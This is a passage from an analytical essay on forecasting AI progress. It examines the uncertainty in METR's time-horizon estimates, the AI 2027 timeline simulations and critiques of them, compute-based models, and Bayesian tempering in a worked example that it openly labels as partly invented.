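In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to a quarter. Alexander Barry then examined other choices in METR's note on modelling assumptions.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
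| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Using private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent systems |
| Errors in human times | About 30% lower (0–60%) | About 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, because METR has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the effect of leaving out the public tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well.

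Assuming a logistic success curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives very short tasks a success probability close to 1, and a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds about 10 bits of log loss. Such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it there. As in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, a wrong assumption about the easy cases distorts the estimate elsewhere.

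Barry tried about a dozen curves and scored them on how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Logistic curves with the same slope for every system predicted best. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%.

To estimate the effect of errors in the human times, Barry added random errors to them, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure, because adding errors of about the existing size sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The correction was small for systems older than Opus 4.5, so it would lower the recent end of METR's trend more than the rest.

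Barry's correction would change the slope only slightly. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Growth from there to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 amounts to 7.2 doublings in about 21 months, or one every 2.9 months. With the correction, it amounts to 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

A later reanalysis of the human times, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which fits with Barry's result. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI systems wrote almost all of the code for this analysis,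 so it needs independent checking.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would appear too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Barry's curves still treat the logarithm of human time as a regular scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI systems. All the systems share one spline, so it is fitted to much more data than a separate spline for each system would be. Barry had tried separate splines, which did no better than the best logistic curves.

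The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are therefore about equally hard for AI systems. A system needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

They scored two versions of their model on held-out families of tasks, using 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Both versions had better average scores than Barry's common-slope curve on all 12. The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these systems' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. The gains for most individual systems were too small to distinguish from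 chance, so the evidence for the spline comes from the pooled scores.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon. After rescaling, the abilities almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart can therefore be a good record of ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong. The speed-up since 2024 must also appear in the abilities, so it is not just a by-product of the flat stretch.

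Their models never use release dates, and they say they do not dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason why the nearly linear relation between log human time and difficulty should continue beyond the longest current tasks, where the curve could become flat or steep. A horizon of 125 working years is at least 8,000 times as long as METR's longest task, or 13 doublings. Even someone who knew how AI ability would grow could not confidently convert that ability into a horizon that long.

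### Levels and the future trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 moves every forecast date by only about five months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. The choice between his linear and quadratic curves moves the forecast date for reaching a 125-year horizon by 31 months.

Kwa makes a related argument in METR's January 2026 note. He writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he still stands by the long-run trend because horizons have risen by several orders of magnitude. Across a 10,000-fold range, or about 13 doublings, overstating the longest horizons by a factor of two changes the slope by only about 8%.

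The argument is weaker for recent years. The time horizon doubled only six times between GPT-4o (5 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so the same error would change the slope by about 17%. Most of the long tasks have never been completed by a human under timed conditions. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that systematic errors in the lengths of these tasks could make METR misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

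Reanalysis can reduce uncertainty about the levels of time horizons by using better success curves and properly treating errors in human times, though METR would also need more human attempts at long tasks. Reanalysis can also test how much the estimated past growth rate depends on particular choices. So far, the estimate has depended little on them within a given period and set of tasks. Reanalysis cannot determine which curve the trend will follow after the data end. To predict that, a forecaster needs later measurements or evidence about what drives progress, such as spending and research methods.

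For much of 2026, METR had trouble providing later measurements. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When the tasks are too short, continued growth can look like a plateau.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public AI systems on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the systems did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of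 the results useful.

The slope may also have changed again. METR spent almost three months at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

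In contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's everyday internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both findings can be right, because everyday work is messier and harder to check than benchmark tasks. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of work the forecast is about. Refitting the data from METR's original tasks cannot show how quickly AI is improving at everyday work.

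Longer tasks will help to separate the trend curves, but a new set of tasks can also change the measured slope, as it did in January 2026. METR would have to run enough older systems on the new set to distinguish real acceleration from the effect of changing the tasks.

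## Simulation models of AI timelines

A trend line can give the date at which AI systems reach a given time horizon. To forecast when AI will automate programming, a forecaster also has to judge what time horizon that requires, how the trend might bend, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Timeline simulations combine these judgements. The forecaster sets a range for each unknown and writes equations connecting them. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times.

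The simulated dates form a distribution whose spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs. Every date comes from the same equations, so doubts about the equations don't widen the distribution. Forecasters usually set the input ranges by judgement rather than computing them as posteriors, so they also decide how much the data affect those ranges.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding in early 2027 and surpassing humans at every cognitive task within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanies the scenario, uses simulations to forecast when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5%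 of its computing power.

The simpler simulation extends METR's trend. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line as a good place to start a forecast, but the simulation adds a good deal to it:

1. Start in March 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Draw the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median is about 1.5 months.
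3. Draw the current doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.
4. Draw the shape of the trend. Lifland gives 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a trend in which each takes 10% more.
5. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better systems in-house than they release.
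6. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

With Lifland's median inputs, the horizon has to double 16.3 times. In step 6, AI help raises the pace of algorithmic progress from 1.1 to 8.5 times normal as the run proceeds, and algorithms count for half of all progress. Working through the steps gives these dates:

| Shape of the trend | Without AI speeding up research | With AI speeding up research |
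|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2031 | June 2028 |
| Superexponential | July 2028 | November 2026 |
| Slowing | May 2039 | August 2032 |

Lifland's full simulation had a median of August 2027, between the dates for the two most likely shapes. The speed-up in step 6 makes even the "exponential" runs accelerate, and the authors later agreed that they should have made this clearer.

The superexponential option brings dates forward because its doubling times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 even without step 6. The horizon a superhuman coder needs therefore matters much less. Raising it from one month to 1,200 years, the bottom and top of Lifland's interval, delays an exponential run by 62 months but a superexponential run by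 only 13.

Lifland trusts a second simulation more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases. The times drawn for different gaps are correlated. If they were independent, errors would cancel out and make the total look too certain.

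Forecasters using the same equations got very different dates. The median was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-authored the work. Their inputs differed. For example, FutureSearch allowed 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, while Lifland allowed 6 and Jurkovic 3. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which Schwarz wrote on behalf of FutureSearch, gives the medians after adjustment for factors outside the simulation as 2028, 2030 and 2033, respectively.

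The simulations also do not independently support the scenario's date. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team ran the timelines forecasts fairly late, when changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. Lifland described the forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

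### titotal's critique and the replies

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model and its code. In one test it describes, a reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take 13 more years on an exponential trend but only 8 more months on the superexponential one.

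The blogger thezvi agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the test exposed a fault, but thought the fault harmless for forecasts that start from the present. On this view, the probabilities of acceleration apply only from today's horizons onwards, and a model may reasonably produce nonsense once progress becomes explosive.

titotal also objected that the 10% reduction per doubling had no range around it and little justification. To show how much it mattered, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The authors conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible.

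titotal found another problem by running the formula for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in this formula that had made the median about nine months too early. The formula they had intended can't give a rate below the normal rate of progress, so it also avoids the implausible result for 2022. Using it would move the exponential date in the table above from June 2028 to April 2029.

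The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's typical path. They also withdrew an argument that shorter delays before public release pointed to superexponential growth, after titotal showed that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it is. They confirmed that they had set the simulation's RE-Bench date using their own judgement, rather than taking it directly from the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They defended this, and later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

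Lifland had meanwhile revised both simulations in May 2025, after feedback from another reader, Peter Johnson. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon simulation and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. These are some of the effects that Lifland measured:

| Change | Time-horizon simulation | Benchmarks-and-gaps simulation |
|---|---|---|
| New equations for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
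| Superexponential growth likelier to start at long horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The new equations had the largest effect in both simulations. Replacing the fixed 10% reduction with a range, as titotal wanted, barely changed the median. The revised median for the time-horizon simulation nevertheless fell well within the original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. The revised simulations still gave a 25–40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027.

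### The case for superexponential growth

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. His claim is about the evidence in the measured horizons and excludes any acceleration from AI speeding up AI research. Lifland mostly agreed about the data, but replied that the superexponential option was included mainly for conceptual reasons.

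The conceptual argument is that long tasks require general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over to even longer tasks. Moving from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks might therefore be much easier than moving from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. thezvi finds this convincing for people, because someone who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard, apart from ageing and changing priorities. titotal doubts that it applies to language models, which learn from examples, because far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

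A second argument, which Lifland and Jurkovic mention but don't rely on, is that a superhuman system should be able to do tasks of any length, so its horizon should be infinite. But METR measures absolute success rates, so an AI system whose success rate keeps falling towards zero on longer tasks can be better than every human and still have a finite horizon.

The 45% weight is therefore mostly a prior, as was the date at which the horizon became infinite in Moss's model. Anyone who rejects the conceptual argument should expect later dates than the simulation gives. The forecasters put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at over 10% even without this source of acceleration, if the rest of the model is right.

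### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced these simulations with the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Its main coding milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman coder is defined by speed and cost targets instead, so dates for the two milestones are not directly comparable.

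The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, and its dates are very sensitive to that setting. The older formula illustrates this sensitivity. With no help from AI, 16.3 doublings, the first taking 4.5 months, take a total of 73 months if doubling times stay constant, 51 if each is 5% shorter than the last, 37 if 10% shorter and 28 if 15% shorter. Nobody can measure this percentage well from a short series.

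Within three months in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift of about a year and a half each. One reason was that the team switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, whose new measurements show a steeper recent trend.

The project also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described. If that ratio held, the scenario's coding milestone would slip from March 2027 to about March 2028. But the grades for 2025 are weak evidence about the shape of the trend, because nine months after the start, the superexponential curve with a 10% reduction is about 9% above the exponential one, a difference much smaller than the error in METR's horizon estimates.

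### Models with other equations

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from different assumptions and get much later dates. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C (the amount of computation used to train a system) multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

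Horizon = F(A × C)

Rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and the model soon settles into this pattern.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that multiplying A × C by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of horizons.

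Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizons within the families. But the relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. They do not consider the test decisive.

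OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

This result depends on the assumption that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic research. Under that assumption, AI researchers could not speed up progress by themselves, however capable they were, which rules out most of what happens in step 6 of the *AI 2027* simulation. The assumption of constant growth up to 2025 is also doubtful, because horizons have grown faster since 2024.

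How much compute growth affects a timeline forecast depends heavily on the model's equations. When Lifland revised the compute growth schedule in the two *AI 2027* simulations in May 2025, the median forecast stayed the same in one and moved by two months in the other. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a slowdown in compute growth can cause years of delay.

Older forecasts also relied heavily on untested equations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model took the amount of computation needed for transformative AI from certain biological reference points, such as the human brain, and estimated when developers could afford that much. Its median was around 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, reports that later analyses with updated trends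 in compute and algorithms moved central estimates from compute-based models to around 2030. It also notes that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades.

### Wide ranges and missing equations

thezvi accepts that the *AI 2027* model gave ranges to too few of its parameters, but argues that its mix of curve shapes was meant to represent the uncertainty as a whole. There is something to this. The mix included a slowing trend, and the intervals were wide enough to contain the later corrections. A forecaster who only wants an interval that contains the eventual date might do reasonably well with very wide inputs.

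But wide inputs don't guarantee a wide range of dates, because the equations determine how much each input matters. In the superexponential runs, a 14,400-fold range for the required horizon produced a spread of only 13 months. Even when the interval is wide enough, the probability of a particular year can be wrong. Removing the superexponential option makes the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much lower, even if both versions allow for dates decades away.

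Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the biological anchors model, and they call for independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of influential forecasts. They also advise planners to use such forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimize around a single date. Outside readers did some of this testing on *AI 2027* and found problems in the equations and code that drawing more values from the input ranges could not have revealed.

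Missing equations can also make a forecaster update wrongly on new data. Suppose every run of a simulation has a constant doubling time. A run that reaches a horizon of 10 working years as late as 2040 then needs a doubling time of about 11 months. If horizons double every four months for a year, the forecaster will discard those slow runs and become more confident in an early date. But Whitfill and colleagues' model also allows fast growth until 2028 followed by a long delay, and a year of fast growth is not evidence against that delay.

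## Robust updating applied to the time-horizon trend

Forecasters of AI progress have made little use of the methods that statisticians developed for misspecified models. The *AI 2027* simulation mixed three trend shapes, and Moss described a half-and-half mix of his quadratic and power-law curves, but both sets of weights came from judgement. No published AI forecast appears to temper the likelihood or assign an explicit probability to trends it doesn't list.

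At least one person has applied stacking to the time-horizon trend. In 2026 Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, extended Moss's model by testing a trend with a break in it, which Moss had skipped because of the computing time. The break fitted best in early 2024, and the trend with the break received 64% of the stacking weight, more than the straight line. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win" and noted that the two trends fitted almost equally well.

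That caution seems right. The fitted slope rose nearly eightfold at the break, from 0.41 to 3.14, while METR's doubling times suggest that the growth rate only slightly more than doubled, so the data probably provide little information about the slope before 2024. The 64% is a stacking weight, not the probability that the trend broke.

Korenblit also modelled the errors in the human times. People's times on the same task had much heavier tails than Moss's suggested distributions allow, and a heavy-tailed distribution scored 67 points higher than the usual log-normal on held-out log score. Allowing for larger errors in the experts' time estimates then changed little, and modelling the noise better did not settle the shape of the trend.

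### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a wide forecast without using any of these formulas. In a 2026 essay, he asks when AI will become transformative, which he loosely defines as being able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and already doubling the pace of science and technology. He argues that people should hold "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones.

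Ord's first reason for a broad forecast is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow forecast gives very little probability to one's peers seeing things more clearly, though they do about half the time. He also points out that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

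Ord is mostly concerned with planning. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and a book takes roughly that long to have an effect. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. But he doesn't think uncertainty allows a government minister to pick whichever date is convenient, because a 20% chance is still too large to ignore.

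One commenter accepted most of this but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The commenter argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at early dates is more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates is if AI comes early. This disputes Ord's plans more than his probabilities. The commenter gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Another commenter objected that people will argue for years over whether AI "could take over". Ord replied that a crisper milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would need a further forecast connecting it to the things that matter.

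Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of three experts, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, is a reasonable approach. But experts who read the same charts can make the same mistake, and the mixed forecast will then contain it too. A broad prior also doesn't determine how far to update when the next AI system comes out.

### A worked forecast

The following illustration uses partly invented evidence. It starts from a time horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast is for when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month, which takes 3.8 doublings. At METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, that happens in about January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. These three trends, labeled fast, middle and slow, each have a prior of one third.

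Suppose ten releases each favour the fast trend over the slow one by 0.5 nats. With normally distributed errors, this is the average gain per release if the fast trend is right and its predictions lie one standard deviation from the slow trend's. The middle trend's predictions are closer to the fast trend's, so each release favours the fast trend over the middle one by only 0.17 nats.

If the releases are independent, the evidence for fast over slow adds up to 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1. But METR tests the systems on many of the same tasks and with similar scaffolds (the software that lets a system use tools), and the results share the same errors in the human times. A forecaster who sets η = 0.2 for this reason counts the ten releases as two, and the odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

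| Trend | Reaches 167 hours | Prior | Posterior, η = 1 | Posterior, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | January 2027 | 33% | 84% | 48% |
| Middle | June 2027 | 33% | 15% | 34% |
| Slow | February 2028 | 33% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Average date | | Mid-July 2027 | Early February 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |

Tempering moves the average arrival date of the month-long horizon by only a little over three months, but it raises the chance that the horizon has still not arrived by the end of 2027 from 0.6% to 18%. For someone deciding whether to prepare for a late arrival, the change in this probability matters much more than the shift in the average date.

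These dates treat the starting horizon as exact, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and reweighting the three trends doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Starting from 5.3 hours, the fast trend gives a date of April 2027 and the slow trend October 2028. Starting from 66 hours, the dates are June and October 2026.

A switching rule instead allows the trend to change between releases. This example uses fixed share with a 5% switching rate and, for simplicity, assumes a new record every two months. After the ten releases, the forecaster gives the fast trend a 72% chance of governing the next release and the slow trend nearly 7%, about ten times its weight under ordinary Bayes. The trend can also change again before the horizon reaches 167 hours, so even if the fast trend holds now, it has only about a 74% chance of lasting through six more releases. With these switches included,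 the average path reaches 167 hours in early March 2027, roughly a month later than under ordinary Bayes.

The forecaster could instead reserve 15% of the probability for trends that nobody has listed, and do so after the update to avoid inventing a likelihood for them. With η = 0.2, the fast, middle and slow trends then have 41%, 29% and 15%. The chance of a month-long horizon by the end of 2027 becomes a range, from 70% if every unlisted trend gets there later to 85% if every one gets there by then. With η = 1, the range is 85% to 99.5%. The forecaster can no longer calculate an average date, because the unlisted trends have no dates. The 15% would also stay the same after ten more releases, because the data never update it.

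### What could justify η = 0.2

The value of 0.2 is a guess, though it is possible to say what would make it right. If every pair of n releases has the same correlation ρ between its errors, the correct power for comparing these trends is

η = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten releases, η = 0.2 corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44. The odds for fast over slow would be 6 to 1 if ρ were 0.2 and 2 to 1 if it were 0.7. Nobody can estimate ρ well from ten releases along a single trend.

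SafeBayes would not find it either. With equal priors on the fast and slow trends alone, its running total after ten such releases exceeds the fast trend's log loss by 0.8 nats at η = 1 and by 2.0 nats at η = 0.2, so it would choose η = 1. Every release favors the fast trend, and a method that scores forecasts against the measured horizons cannot distinguish a consistent trend from a consistent measurement error.

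The tasks are a better source of evidence, since there are many more of them than releases. METR already resamples its tasks to compute intervals, so it could also recalculate the log odds between the fast and slow trends for each resampled set and see how much they vary. If ten independent releases provide 5 nats of evidence in total, the log odds should have a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats, while η = 0.2 would imply about 7.1. This test would detect errors from the choice of tasks, but miss a problem that affects all of them, such as a poor scaffold.

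The horizon estimates for different releases probably share some error. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the leading systems' horizons lay in 2025. A few unusual tasks could therefore have raised or lowered the estimates for several releases together. The estimated doubling time has also depended on who calculated it and when. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Five months later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was much shorter, even on its old tasks.

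However, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler's variations hardly changed the doubling time. Ordinary uncertainty about the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A forecaster should therefore discount the data more when estimating the level of a horizon than the slope of the trend.

Errors are damaging when they affect new systems more than old ones, as did the curve-fitting mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March. The fast and slow trends diverge by one doubling every 163 days, so a correction that lowered only the newest horizons by 20% would remove about 52 days of divergence. ErnestScribbler's systematic error of a factor of 2.3 could account for about six months of divergence if it affected only the newest systems.

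Instead of tempering, one could therefore model the error as an unknown bias of limited size. The first few releases are then weak evidence, because the bias could explain them. If fast growth continues for two years, the bias can no longer explain it and the evidence becomes strong. Tempering with a fixed η, by contrast, discounts the later releases as heavily as the first. But this alternative assumes that the bias stays limited, which is doubtful if the errors in human times grow with task length.

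### The cost of updating too slowly

Suppose that growth has accelerated, and a forecaster starts with odds of 9 to 1 on the slow trend over the fast one. If each release provides half a nat of evidence for the fast trend, the forecaster will favour it after 5 releases with ordinary Bayesian updating, and after 22 with η = 0.2. If records come every two months, those releases take ten months and more than three and a half years, respectively. Over the longer period, the horizon would grow to about 300 times what the slow trend predicted at the start.

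Coarsening would be worse. Setting α = 2.5 gives η = 0.2 for ten releases, but however many releases there are, they never count as more than 2.5. The evidence can then never exceed odds of 3.5 to 1, so the forecaster never stops favouring the slow trend. Adding a 5% switching rate (fixed share) to the tempered update shortens the delay from 22 releases to 11. Part of that gain is spurious, because with two trends, fixed share pulls the forecast towards even odds whatever the data are.

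In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a case of slow updating. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast the leading time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure slightly because recent growth might be faster. The doubling time since 2024 on METR's old tasks implied about 65 hours. Cotra's median was therefore equivalent to giving the faster trend only about a fifth of the weight on a logarithmic scale.

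Opus 4.6 appeared three weeks later with its 12-hour horizon, and by early March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate alone would not justify so large a change, because its 95% interval was so wide that a heavily tempered update would barely have moved the forecast. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. A forecaster who tempers one summary number can easily overlook evidence of this kind.

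Many forecasters revised their forecasts again in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thezvi writes that many of the new forecasts look like corrections of an earlier failure to update, but worries that some forecasters are now overreacting.

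The cautious forecasters had a defence, since Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic complaining that the METR report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. It is reasonable to give less weight to an estimate that outsiders cannot check, but lowering η for the whole dataset would also discount published task results.

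How much delay in updating is tolerable depends on what the forecast is for. Switching to the fast trend by mistake might lead someone to abandon a five-year project unnecessarily, while updating too slowly could leave a safety plan unfinished when the systems arrive. thezvi thinks a plan is poor if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date. A forecaster can take precautions based on a 48% chance of the fast trend, without waiting to be sure of it.

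### Trends that no weighting can produce

With a 12-hour start, every combination of the fast, middle and slow trends gives an average date between January 2027 and February 2028, so no value of η can move the average outside that range. If the first doubling instead takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 167 hours in late November 2026, before the earliest date on the list.

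The use of AI in research is a plausible cause of such acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that it produced about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. If AI takes over more of that research, the doubling time could keep shrinking. Companies or governments could also decide to slow development, as thezvi notes, and the slow trend does not describe a pause followed by renewed growth. Information about research methods or company plans is more useful for choosing among such trends than re-estimating η from the same ten releases.

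The horizon might also stop being a good measure before it reaches a month. Cotra observes that a one-hour task is very hard to divide among several people, whereas a month-long project often splits into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage one another's work, they might make progress on projects of almost any length. The horizon would then jump, whatever its earlier doubling time. Cotra thinks splitting up projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But she thinks it may work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

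Difficulty could instead rise more steeply on long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's doubts about horizons beyond METR's longest tasks apply here, because 167 hours is more than five times the length of those tasks. A forecaster has to put a range on how difficulty changes between 30 and 167 hours, and only results on tasks of those lengths can narrow that range.

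## How forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

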